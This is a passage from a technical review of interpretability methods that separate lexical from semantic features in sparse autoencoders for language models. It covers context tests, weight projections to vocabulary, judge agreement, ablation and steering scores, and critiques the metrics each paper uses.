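Among the neurons that recur across GPT-2 models with different random seeds, the most common type the researchers found was the unigram neuron, which activates almost exactly when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. These neurons were mostly in the first two layers. When the researchers shifted the labels by one position, they also found neurons that respond to the previous token, most often in layers 4–6. One fires when the previous token contains a comma. Such a feature would have a low $R_T$ even though it follows a surface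 pattern, so a low $R_T$ shows that context matters but not that the feature tracks meaning.

Recent decompositions of this kind apply to whole hidden states rather than single features. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) groups positions by the next token and finds that 79–91% of the variance lies within these groups in all models except GPT-2 XL, where the share is 69%. Because the groups depend on the next token, these figures don't measure how much variance remains once the current token is fixed. They also average over all directions, which could hide many features that depend only on the current token.

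The same work also splits the between-token part into differences between and within categories of tokens. This could help separate the month feature from the every-bank feature, which $R_T$ alone puts in the same class. With "month names" as a category, all of the month feature's variance would lie between categories. If "bank" belonged to a category of 100 equally common business words, only about 1% of the every-bank feature's variance would lie between categories. The drawback is that someone has to choose the categories first.

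We can also add a label for the context. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) measures how much hidden-state variance remains once both the current token and the task behind the text are known. The remainder shrinks as the context grows and is smaller in later layers. For the financial-bank feature, adding the word's sense would raise the explained share from 0.50 to 1. This increase would show which kind of context matters, which $R_T$ can't show.

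### Which contexts a feature selects

Another option is to measure how much the text around a feature's activations varies. Let $p(c)$ be the share of the feature's activations that occur in context $c$, such as a topic or a nearby word. The entropy of these shares is low when the feature activates in only a few contexts.

This number means little without the same entropy for the token itself. The following example assumes that half the occurrences of "bank" are in texts about finance, a quarter in texts about rivers and a quarter in texts about aviation, where planes bank to turn, and that "escrow" occurs only in texts about finance.

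| Feature | Entropy of topics when it fires | Entropy of topics for its token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every-bank feature | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 0 |
| Financial-bank feature | 0 bits | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| A feature for every "escrow" | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

The "escrow" feature and the financial-bank feature have similar raw entropy, but the "escrow" feature does not depend on context at all. It fires in a narrow range of contexts only because the word "escrow" appears in few contexts.

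For a feature that fires on several tokens, the baseline has to mix the contexts of those tokens in the proportions in which the feature fires on them:

$$q(c) = \sum_t P(t \mid \text{fires})\,P(c \mid t)$$

The debt feature fires on commas and articles, which occur everywhere, so its baseline is broad and the difference is large.

Subtracting entropies can still miss a change of context. If 70% of a token's occurrences are in finance and 30% in travel, while 30% of a feature's firings on it are in finance and 70% in travel, the two entropies are equal and their difference is zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_c p(c)\log_2 \frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$, compares the shares context by context and gives 0.49 bits here, so we think it is the better choice.

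Either version requires a set of contexts. Gurnee and colleagues used the source of each text and hand-labelled topics from a statistical topic model, and acknowledge that many interpretable neurons remained uncategorised. If the topics are too coarse to separate savings banks from river banks, the financial-bank feature will look like the every-bank feature. Sample size also limits entropy, which can't exceed 4.32 bits for twenty examples, so the baseline should use the same number of occurrences. The month feature scores 0 whichever version is used, because it fires on every month name in every context.

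### Running each token alone

The measures so far require a lot of text, but *Tokenized SAEs* uses a test that requires almost none. It gives the model a start-of-text marker followed by a single token, records which features fire on that token, and repeats this for the whole vocabulary. Any feature that fires in this test can do so without preceding words.

This test produced the 76% figure for layer 8 of the public GPT-2 dictionaries. The denominator appears to be the full dictionary of 24,576 features. If so, about 5,900 features (24%) did not fire on any lone token.

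Of the 76% of features that fired, 39% apparently matched on the token that activates them most strongly, and 66% matched on at least one token. That is about 30% and about 50% of the whole dictionary. The paper estimates that overall, 35–45% of features reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs.

We think the lower figures are more informative than the 76%, because each feature has 50,257 chances to fire. Even a feature that fired at random on one in 10,000 lone tokens would have a 99% chance of passing. The paper recommends requiring a minimum activation, since a weak activation probably means the feature has detected nothing.

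Features that fail the test don't necessarily need a long context. Most of the layer 8 features responded to at least one of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. The researchers inspected the rest and found that they showed more interesting semantic behaviour.

A feature can also pass the test without being tied to a token. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) trained dictionaries on the outputs of attention heads, using prompts that never contained class words such as "fish" or "birds". It then ran each class word and compared its 32 strongest features with the 32 that fired most often on prompts about members of the class. The overlap was 15 for mammals, 22 for birds, 23 for fish and 25 for reptiles. Features that fire on nearly every prompt would inflate these numbers, so it would help to compare each class word with prompts about other classes too. Still, the result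 suggests a lone word can activate features that normally respond to context.

The isolated-token test would therefore probably misclassify the debt feature as context-free, since it may well fire on a lone "creditors", and perhaps the financial-bank feature too. The test correctly classifies the month feature as context-free, though that feature still has something to do with meaning. When the researchers labelled the first 21 features of the layer 8 dictionary by hand, they described nine as responding to a single token and four to a collection of tokens. One collection was "solved", "addressed" and "resolved", and the paper counts such features among the uninteresting ones.

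### Taking the token out of the dictionary

*Tokenized SAEs* attributes these features partly to the training data. Short sequences are far more common than long ones, so a dictionary can reduce its error by memorising them. The proposed remedy gives the dictionary a separate vector for each token $t$, which it adds to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

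Each lookup vector starts as the model's activation for that token alone, and training then adjusts it. The features no longer have to reconstruct the part of the activation that the token determines.

In the resulting dictionaries, fewer than 5% of the features fired on any token presented on its own. This figure may count only strong activations, in which case it isn't directly comparable with the 76%. But the model and layer were the same, so the number of context-free features depends heavily on what the dictionary has to reconstruct.

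The researchers also scored 20 features from each of five layer 8 dictionaries without knowing which dictionary each feature came from. They rated complexity from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics) and consistency from 1 (no pattern) to 5 (no exceptions).

| Dictionary | Mean consistency | Mean complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Public dictionary | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Standard | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Standard with token lookup | 3.4 | 2.9 |
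| TopK | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| TopK with token lookup | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The lookup raised complexity by 1.8 points in the standard dictionary and 1.3 in the TopK one. However, the public dictionary scored 1.4 points above the standard one without any lookup, so differences in training can evidently matter about as much as the lookup. The paper calls the results preliminary because the sample is small, and we agree.

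### Cutting the context short

A feature that doesn't fire on a lone token may need anywhere from one more word to a whole paragraph of context. To measure this, *Tokenized SAEs* takes the text that activates a feature most strongly and feeds the model only the last token of that text, then the last two, and so on. The score is the smallest number of tokens at which the activation becomes positive, or at which it reaches 90% of its maximum.

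The two thresholds can classify the same feature differently. In "She paid the cheque into the bank", the financial-bank feature might fire weakly on "bank" alone and reach 90% only once "cheque" is included. It would then look context-free by the first threshold and context-dependent by the second.

Dictionaries with a token lookup had fewer features that needed only one token, and more at every length above two tokens. Features in layer 5 became active after fewer tokens than features in layer 10, which fits the idea that later layers use more context. However, a feature for the last word of a fixed five-word phrase would need five tokens and still be entirely lexical.

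The choice of text is also a weakness. The strongest example for the debt feature probably ends in a word like "creditors", which may be enough to activate the feature on its own. Activating it on a comma in the same passage would take much more context. Repeating the test on examples from the whole range of activations would show this difference.

### Moving tokens into other texts

We can replace the context instead of removing it. Ma and colleagues did this to check whether features that seem to represent reasoning respond to reasoning itself or to words that go with it, such as "wait" and "therefore". In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning text and other text. They then inserted a few of each feature's top tokens, or short sequences of them, into text without reasoning.

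For each feature, the researchers calculated Cohen's $d$, the increase in average activation divided by the pooled standard deviation. They called a feature token-driven if $d$ was at least 0.8, partially token-driven from 0.5 up to 0.8, weakly token-driven from 0.2 up to 0.5, and context-dependent below 0.2, with additional requirements for statistical significance. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates activated after the insertions. This range can't be used to estimate the share for a whole dictionary, because the researchers selected these features for their link with reasoning text.

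The thresholds also make it fairly easy for a feature to count as token-driven. Each feature is classified by its strongest effect across several kinds of insertion, one of which also inserts some of the words that usually precede the token. In addition, $d$ divides the increase in activation by the spread of activations, which can be tiny. Suppose a feature's activation averages 0 in ordinary text with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.3 after the insertion with a standard deviation of 0.3. With samples of equal size, $d$ is about 1.3, so the feature counts as token-driven even if its activation reaches 20 in real reasoning. Reporting the activation after insertion as a fraction of the feature's usual strength would show how small the increase is.

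On this test, the financial-bank feature would probably count as token-driven, because "bank" often keeps its default sense in a text about something else. The debt feature might too, if "creditors" alone activates it.

Ma and colleagues used a language model to write counterexamples for the features classified as context-dependent. Some were texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and others were paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No feature met all their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Such paraphrases are also useful for testing other features, because they change the words but keep the meaning.

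Ma and colleagues also offer a simplified mathematical account of why dictionaries might favour tokens. They model an activation as a fixed cue of strength $a$ plus a contextual part of strength $b$, which is spread at random over $k-1$ directions. A sparsity penalty $\lambda$ reduces each coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets the small ones to zero. The expected energy (squared length) that survives from the contextual part is at most

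$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

With $a = b = 1$, 100 contextual directions and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8, while at most 5% of the contextual energy remains. This argument depends on the contextual part having no stable direction of its own. A frequent topic such as debt may well have one, so we don't expect all context-dependent features to disappear. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments.

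### Words with several senses

Words with more than one meaning make it possible to keep the token fixed while the meaning changes. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a target word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different meanings in the other half. For example, "space" has different meanings in a sentence about astronauts and a sentence about a gap between teeth.

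They recorded which feature was most active on the target word in each sentence. Ideally, two sentences would have the same top feature when the word means the same thing in both, and different top features when it doesn't. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top feature, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features.

In the smallest GPT-2, specificity rose from around layer 6 onward. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that deeper layers do more to distinguish meanings. In layer 4, specificity was clearly higher for dictionaries trained on the output of attention than for those trained on the MLP output or the residual stream.

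Specificity alone can't support these conclusions. As Minegishi and colleagues point out, a dictionary that activates features at random gets the highest possible specificity, because its top feature almost always changes. Suppose the top feature changes in 90% of the different-meaning pairs and 88% of the same-meaning pairs. Specificity is then 0.90, even though the features hardly respond to meaning. Recall is only 0.12, so specificity plus recall minus 1 is 0.02, which better reflects that weak response. The attention dictionary had a lower F1 score, which combines recall with precision, so its top features may simply have been less stable. The number of active features also rose with depth, which gives the top feature more opportunities to change.

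The test also evaluates a whole dictionary, using only the strongest feature in each sentence. If the every-bank feature is the most active one in both sentences, the pair counts as a failure even when the financial-bank feature fires in only one. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. In one of their examples, "ball" refers to a dance, but the top feature promotes "oons" and "oon", which would complete "balloons" and "balloon". Comparing each feature's activation across the senses of a word would be a better way to sort individual features. This would classify both bank features correctly, but it would still group the month feature with the lexical ones, since "March" activates it in any sense.

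### Steadiness over neighbouring tokens

Bhalla and colleagues treat persistence over neighbouring tokens as the mark of a semantic feature, and they build this assumption into the training of their temporal sparse autoencoders.

They designate 20% of the features as high-level and train these to reconstruct the activation as well as possible on their own. The remaining low-level features then fill in what is missing. An extra training term encourages the high-level features $z$ to be similar at neighbouring positions of the same text and different between texts. One half of it is

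$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity and $i$ and $j$ index the $N$ texts in a batch. The other half swaps the roles of the two positions. Comparing different texts prevents the features from becoming constant everywhere.

The steadiness measure averages, over active features, each feature's largest change between neighbouring tokens relative to the change in the model's activation. Lower values mean steadier features. The Matryoshka dictionary in the table has the same split into two groups but no term for steadiness.

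| Model | Dictionary | All features | High-level | Low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Temporal | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia 160M | Matryoshka | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Temporal | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The high-level features are steadier, but the average over all features barely changes. The training term seems mainly to sort steady and unsteady features into separate groups.

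The score is flawed because it uses the largest change in a feature's strength, which can be the same for a feature that stays on and one that fires once. The largest change is 10 both when the debt feature switches on at a strength of 10 halfway through a text and stays there, and when the every-bank feature fires once at a strength of 10. A better measure would be how often a feature that fires at one position also fires at the next, compared with how often it fires overall.

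Bhalla and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the features, using multiple-choice exam questions. Temporal dictionaries did better than the others at identifying a question's subject (a proxy for semantics) and which question a token came from (a proxy for context), and about as well at identifying parts of speech. But every token in a question has the same subject and question labels, so any feature that changes little from token to token has an advantage on them, whatever it represents. A fairer test would include a semantic label that changes from word to word, such as word sense.

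One of their variations is more informative about whether longer persistence is a sign of meaning. When they compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour, accuracy rose by 0.11 for context but fell by 0.10 for syntax and 0.02 for semantics. If longer persistence were a sign of meaning, we would expect semantics to improve as well. Persistence seems to help more with recognising a particular passage than with recognising its subject.

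Many steady features aren't about meaning in the usual sense. Some of the most active features in Bhalla and colleagues' examples are for formal language and for text within quotation marks. When the researchers joined unrelated texts, some features from an earlier text kept firing in a later one. The researchers suggest that the model retains the earlier context, which is plausible, but such a feature doesn't describe the text it is firing on. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), which examines features that fire very often, finds some that stay active over coherent chunks of text and may represent ideas. It also finds features that depend on the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Such features could easily change slowly without representing any idea.

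A test for steadiness can also wrongly classify semantic features as lexical, as it does with the financial-bank and month features, whose meanings apply only briefly. The dictionary can also make a steady meaning look brief. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priors in Time* that ordinary sparse autoencoders treat each position as independent of the others. In the two models they studied, the activations at the 500 preceding positions could reconstruct up to 80% of the variance of an activation. They also argue that a dictionary with too few active features will switch between sets of features even when the activation changes only slightly. If so, several short-lived features may stand for something the model represents continuously.

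Lubana and colleagues therefore split each activation into a part that is predictable from the context and a part that is new, and apply the sparsity constraint only to the new part. This way, they don't have to decide in advance which features are semantic. But predictable information isn't necessarily semantic, since the layout of a table is as predictable as its topic.

The dictionaries in *Beyond Token Scale* go furthest in this direction, because they produce a single activation for each stretch of 128 tokens. The language model that describes each feature is prompted for a topic, domain, style, intent or discourse function, and told not to look for a trigger token. This suits the debt feature, but a feature that responded to the word "bank" anywhere in the stretch would probably get a description about finance, because the instructions rule out the simpler description.

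## Reading a feature's tokens from its weights

The scores so far come from running the model, and most of them change with the choice of text. A feature's weights don't depend on the text, so we can compare them with the model's vocabulary matrices to list the tokens the feature is aligned with, without using a corpus. The list doesn't show whether the feature responds to the tokens' spelling or their meaning.

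### The two projections

Liu and Deng give each feature two sets of token scores, one from its encoder vector $e_i$ and one from its decoder vector $d_i$:

$$s^{\text{in}}_i = W_E\,e_i, \qquad s^{\text{out}}_i = W_U\,\text{Norm}(d_i)$$

Here $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and Norm is the normalization that the model applies just before the unembedding.

The input scores estimate which tokens switch the feature on. The score for "bank" is the dot product the encoder would compute, before adding its bias, if the activation consisted only of the embedding of "bank". In later layers the activation contains much more than the token's embedding, so we expect the input scores to be most reliable in early layers. The output scores estimate which tokens the feature promotes, and are the logit lens applied to a single feature.

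Neither set of scores depends on context. The feature for every use of "bank" and the feature for only its financial sense could both have "bank" at the top of their input lists, because the embedding matrix has one row for the token, whatever its sense.

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) address this by checking the input list against the model. They use transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. A token becomes a candidate if its score is an outlier, which in GPT-2 means at least 4 standard deviations above the mean. They also take candidates from strongly connected features in earlier layers, then run all the candidates through the model and keep only those that activate the feature.

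The check matters because some outliers arise by chance. If the scores followed a normal distribution, then for each feature about 1.6 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would exceed the threshold. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also warn that weights alone can mislead for context-dependent features. They have no similar check for the output list, which they treat as optional.

In a tied model, the two lists would be nearly the same if each feature's encoder and decoder vectors pointed in the same direction. In the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries, the average cosine similarity between the two vectors is about 0.8, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. It is much lower in the Llama 3.1 dictionaries, where the two vocabulary matrices also differ, so the lists can be very different.

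*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared the possible pairings of vector and matrix on small random samples. The decoder vector generally gave better descriptions than the encoder vector, and the unembedding matrix better ones than the embedding matrix. This is a little surprising, because the metric concerns a feature's inputs. One of the comparisons used only five features per dictionary, so the ranking is tentative. Liu and Deng keep the input projection because in Llama 3.1 it finds early-layer features that the output projection misses.

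### Three criteria for a coherent list

Every feature has a list of tokens, even if it has nothing to do with particular tokens, so Liu and Deng test whether the list is coherent. They considered 23 measures, such as the number of distinct prefixes and the share of tokens that begin with a space. They chose three that were only moderately correlated, with average rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. The three are therefore complementary, but their correlations don't show that any of them measures meaning.

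The first criterion, Levenshtein similarity, compares spellings. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The similarity is

$$1 - \frac{d_{\text{Lev}}(t, t')}{\max(|t|, |t'|)}$$

averaged over all pairs among the ten highest-scoring tokens. Liu and Deng illustrate it with "http", "HTTP" and "https", which they describe as variants of one concept.

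The formula appears to treat uppercase and lowercase letters as different characters, since applying it this way to the ten published tokens for a feature about "Ex" gives exactly the published score of 0.3296. With case treated this way, "http" and "https" have a similarity of 0.8, but "http" and "HTTP" have a similarity of 0. The tokens " cold" and " gold" also score 0.8.

The second criterion is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the same ten tokens. It measures whether the model represents them as related, which can happen for words with similar meanings, similar spellings or both.

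The third, top-100 entropy, measures how far the feature favours a few tokens over the rest. It applies softmax to the 100 highest scores $s_j$:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} e^{s_k}}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{100} p_j \ln p_j$$

Unlike token distribution entropy, top-100 entropy doesn't depend on where the feature fires. A feature can fire on hundreds of token types and still have a low top-100 entropy if it promotes a single token type.

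### Where the cut-offs come from

A feature counts as semantic if it passes all three criteria. None of the measures has a natural cut-off, so Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the measure's median in a single calibration layer and use the same values in every other layer. The calibration layer is about two thirds of the way through the model for the output projection and an early layer for the input projection. The last column of the table converts the entropy into an effective number of tokens.

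| Projection | Model | Calibration layer | Minimum Levenshtein similarity | Minimum cosine similarity | Maximum entropy | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Gemma 2 2B | 16 | 0.157 | 0.292 | 0.612 | 1.8 |
| Output | Gemma 2 9B | 27 | 0.195 | 0.332 | 0.550 | 1.7 |
| Output | Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 0.154 | 0.092 | 2.911 | 18.4 |
| Input | Gemma 2 2B | 3 | 0.149 | 0.282 | 4.6048 | 99.96 |
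| Input | Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 0.153 | 0.348 | 4.6050 | 99.98 |
| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 0.144 | 0.028 | 4.5976 | 99.2 |

The cut-offs are relative to each model's own features, so "semantic" means something different in each row. On the output side, a Gemma feature has to concentrate on fewer than two effective tokens, while a Llama feature can spread over 18.

On the input side, the entropy cut-offs are almost equal to the maximum of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6052$, so a feature can pass even if its top 100 tokens have nearly equal shares. The cut-offs are probably this high because the input projection has no normalization step, and the raw scores differ too little for softmax to separate them.

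Such tiny differences depend on the length of the encoder vector. In a ReLU dictionary, doubling a feature's encoder vector and bias and halving its decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but puts the entropy about four times as far below its maximum. Training methods that fix the length of the decoder vector remove this ambiguity, but the input-side entropy still doesn't test whether a feature favours a few tokens.

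The share of features that pass depends largely on the chosen percentile. On the output side, an average of 50.5% of Gemma 2 9B features pass with cut-offs at the 25th percentile of strictness, 25.6% at the median, and 10.0% at the 75th percentile. The ranking of layers by pass rate is more stable, so these scores are better for comparing layers than for estimating how many semantic features a model has.

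### "Semantic" features that others call lexical

Liu and Deng print several Gemma 2 9B features that pass all three criteria. Four of them show how much the category covers:

| Some of the top tokens | Levenshtein similarity | Cosine similarity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| freezer, refrigeration, ice, chilled, cold | 0.315 | 0.424 | 0.084 |
| positive, favorable, triumphant, prosperous | 0.401 | 0.355 | 0.029 |
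| your, Your, yours, and the Korean for "you" | 0.358 | 0.360 | 0.001 |
| Ex, ex, EX, exh, exc | 0.330 | 0.480 | 0.463 |

The first two lists contain different words with related meanings, as most people would expect from a semantic feature. The "your" and "Ex" features are the earlier examples of how broad the category is. The "Ex" list scores higher than the freezer list on both similarity measures, so the criteria can't separate shared meaning from shared spelling.

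Other researchers would call some of these features lexical. Cho and colleagues describe single-token features as "lexical identity detectors", but these features often have coherent output lists too. In GPT-2, the top output token under the logit lens is the same token that activates the feature most strongly for 89% of their single-token features, compared with 12% of the others. A feature for every "http" could therefore be classified as clearly semantic in one paper and clearly lexical in the other.

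Liu and Deng's label "non-semantic" is also confusing. It means that a feature has no coherent token list, which doesn't make the feature lexical. A sarcasm feature, for instance, might respond to meaning in many contexts without promoting any particular words. It would be non-semantic in their terms but a good example of a semantic feature under most other definitions.

Liu and Deng also use the term "token-coherent", which describes the category better. A token-coherent feature may be lexical, semantic or both.

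Researchers differ in how much they infer from a coherent list. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) uses output lists to check that features encode "semantically coherent concepts". *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), which looks for features of informal language across several languages, treats the lists only as supporting evidence. Features it identified from Hebrew or Russian text alone often had English tokens in their output lists, so the lists alone would have suggested features for English slang.

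### Agreement with a language-model judge

To validate the criteria, Liu and Deng used Llama 3 70B Instruct to judge whether each feature's top five tokens express one coherent meaning. They didn't show the judge how the criteria had classified the feature. For each of eight layers per model and projection, they gave it 1,000 features that passed all three criteria and 1,000 that failed all three.

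They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The mean was 0.83, and values ranged from 0.80 to 0.87 across the three models and two projections. Because the two groups were the same size, a kappa of 0.83 means the verdicts matched on about 92% of features.

The result shows that the criteria are good at separating clearly coherent lists from clearly incoherent ones. It is weaker evidence about the features in between, because the judge saw none that passed only one or two criteria. There are probably many of these. If the three measures followed a normal distribution with correlations of about 0.6, a little over 40% of the features in the calibration layer would pass only one or two. If the judge called half of them coherent, agreement over the whole layer would fall from 92% to about 74%.

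The judge also used much the same definition of "semantic" as the criteria. It was told to count "run", "runs" and "running" as one coherent meaning, and likewise "Cat", "CAT" and "cat". One worked example in its prompt is a list of five forms of "pull", with the answer "yes". The instructions do exclude tokens that only share a few letters, but the top five tokens of the "Ex" feature are all capitalization and spacing variants of "ex", so the judge would probably accept them. High agreement is therefore evidence that a list is coherent, but not that the feature is abstract.

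Liu and Deng use only the judge to validate the input projection. The judge is given only the list of tokens, so its verdict can't show whether they activate the feature. Running the tokens through the model, as Golimblevskaia and colleagues do, would test this directly.

### Removing the feature

For the output projection, Liu and Deng also tested whether features affect the tokens on their lists. They selected 100 token-coherent features in each of eight layers of Gemma 2 9B and eight layers of Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, they took the text that activates it most strongly, cut it off at the peak, and set the feature to zero. They then measured how much the logit of the feature's top output token changed.

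Each token-coherent feature was compared with a control feature from the same layer that failed all three criteria, fired at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length. Removing the token-coherent feature changed the token's logit more than removing the control in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the control. Even a change of 0.8 alters the token's odds relative to an unaffected token by a factor of about 2.2.

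This is good evidence that the output list identifies a token the feature really influences. However, the comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two groups, for two reasons:

- The features differ in activation strength. Removing a feature subtracts its decoder vector multiplied by its activation, and Liu and Deng matched only the length of the vector. The token-coherent feature is at its peak in the chosen text, while the other feature merely happens to be active there.
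- Both changes concern the token-coherent feature's top token. The other feature may affect different tokens.

The second reason can't explain everything, because the token-coherent features also had a much larger effect on the whole next-token distribution. Differences in activation strength could contribute to this larger effect.

The test uses the absolute size of the change, so it doesn't show whether removing a feature lowers the logit, as the projection predicts. It also doesn't show what activates the feature. A feature that fires on every "bank" and one that fires on discussions of finance could both pass by promoting "bank".

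### Finding single-token features from the decoder

Cho and colleagues use weights for a narrower purpose. Their activation test, based on gap ratio and purity, finds almost no single-token features in LlamaScope, a public set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest this is because the dictionaries were converted from TopK to JumpReLU after training, which changed the distribution of activations. They therefore built a second detector that uses weights instead of activations.

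The detector calculates the cosine similarity between a feature's decoder vector and every row of the embedding matrix. It selects a feature if it meets these conditions:

- The relative gap between the two highest similarities is above the 99th percentile for that layer.
- The highest similarity is above 0.2.
- The closest token is not whitespace or a special token.

The decoder detector finds 2,872 single-token features in the 32 LlamaScope dictionaries, while the activation test finds none. This difference is largely due to their cut-offs. The activation test requires a gap ratio of at least 0.3, but the ratios in LlamaScope reach only 0.17, so no feature could pass, whatever it responds to. The decoder detector adapts its gap cut-off to each layer so that 1% of features always exceed it, even if no feature in the layer is tied to a single token.

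Each dictionary has 32,768 features, so the 99th-percentile cut-off lets the detector find at most 328 (1%) per layer. It finds exactly 328 in layer 1 and 1,485 in layers 0 to 4 together, about 91% of the maximum. The count in these layers therefore mostly reflects the choice of percentile. A 95th-percentile cut-off could have produced up to five times as many.

In later layers, the other conditions have more influence, and the count falls to 53 in layer 8 and one in layer 31. Selected features must have a similarity above 0.2 to a token embedding. For a random direction in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space, the highest similarity to any of the model's 128,256 token embeddings would be only about 0.07 if the embeddings were spread evenly. The selected features are therefore aligned with a token, but their number doesn't measure how common single-token features are.

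The percentile also affects comparisons between dictionaries. Cho and colleagues applied the detector to layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found that 0.92–0.99% of features were single-token in six of the eight dictionary types with about 16,000 features. They conclude that the activation function makes little difference to how common these features are. But any dictionary with enough aligned features would score just below 1%, so the similarity between the percentages is weak evidence for that conclusion. The values for the other two types, 0.38% and 0.42%, are more informative because they can't be explained by the percentile.

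A 1% limit can also hide a concentration of single-token features in one layer. The activation test found 331 in layer 0 of the smallest GPT-2, but the limit would have allowed at most 246. Cho and colleagues contrast this concentration with Gemma 2 2B, where single-token features are spread over many layers. The GPT-2 figures come from the activation test and the Gemma figures from the decoder detector, so the difference in method may explain part of the contrast.

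### Does an aligned decoder mean a single-token feature?

Cho and colleagues checked that all 2,872 LlamaScope features fire on their supposed token at least once in 4,096 text sequences. Removing the feature lowered that token's logit in 88.3% of cases. These checks show that the features are related to their tokens, but a single-token feature must also not fire on other tokens. The month feature could pass both checks with "March" as its supposed token. Measuring what share of each feature's activation falls on its supposed token would show whether it is a single-token feature.

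They also argue that the two detectors are consistent, because the single-token features that the activation test found in GPT-2 have decoder vectors close to their token's embedding. The average similarity is 0.67, compared with 0.39 for other features. This shows that single-token features tend to have decoder vectors close to a token's embedding, but the LlamaScope count relies on the converse, that features with such vectors are single-token.

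The result also depends on which matrix is used. In Llama, which is untied, the detector compares the decoder vector with the input embeddings, so it can miss a late-layer feature that promotes one output token. In the last layer, it finds one single-token feature, while Liu and Deng's output projection classifies over half of the features as token-coherent. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *VASAE* that untied models allow more than one choice of matrix and that the unembedding matrix may suit later layers better.

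Their own method shows that alignment depends strongly on how the dictionary is trained. They add a term to the training objective that pulls each decoder vector towards its nearest token embedding. In GPT-2, this gave 89–94% of features in layers 0 to 10 a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 to some token, and the dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as a standard one. Although nearly every feature in such a dictionary points at a token, Cho and colleagues' detector would still select at most 1% of them.

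## Measuring what a feature does to the output

A token list read from the weights is a prediction about what a feature does. Researchers can test it by changing the feature's activation and seeing how the model's output changes. They can amplify the feature, which is also how they steer a model's text towards a chosen concept, or remove it where it normally fires (ablation).

### The input score and the output score

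In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) study which features are worth steering with. They distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what it writes. They score each feature for both roles using one list $\ell$, the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature's decoder vector.

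For the input score, they take 20 to 100 texts that strongly activate the feature and note the token where the activation peaks in each text. If $T$ is the collection of peak tokens, then

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the feature's activation by 10 times the highest activation of any feature there. Let $\ell^*$ be the listed token that ranks highest in the model's prediction, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, and let $|V|$ be the size of the vocabulary. Then

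$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\right) p(\ell^*), \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

In practice, a token's rank hardly affects the output score. Gemma 2, the model studied, has about 256,000 vocabulary items, so even a token ranked 1,000th keeps 99.6% of its probability in the formula. The score is therefore close to the gain in probability of one token.

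### "Primary" and "hair"

Two features from Gemma 2 2B illustrate the scores:

| | Feature in layer 8 | Feature in layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Top logit-lens tokens | forms of "primary" | forms of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |

Finding 37 matches in 45 texts would give an input score of 0.822. The list has only 20 tokens, so the score must count repeated matches of the same token. It therefore measures how often the feature peaks on a listed token. The "hair" feature never peaked on a listed token in the texts.

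The output score of 0.808 means amplifying the "hair" feature gives one listed token a probability of about 81% right after "In my experience,". For the "primary" feature, the gain is about 5 in a million. A uniform distribution over the vocabulary would give each token a probability of about 4 in a million.

Arad and colleagues also let the model continue "She saw a" with each feature amplified. At a well-chosen strength, the "hair" feature produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. At high strength, the "primary" feature produced "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary".

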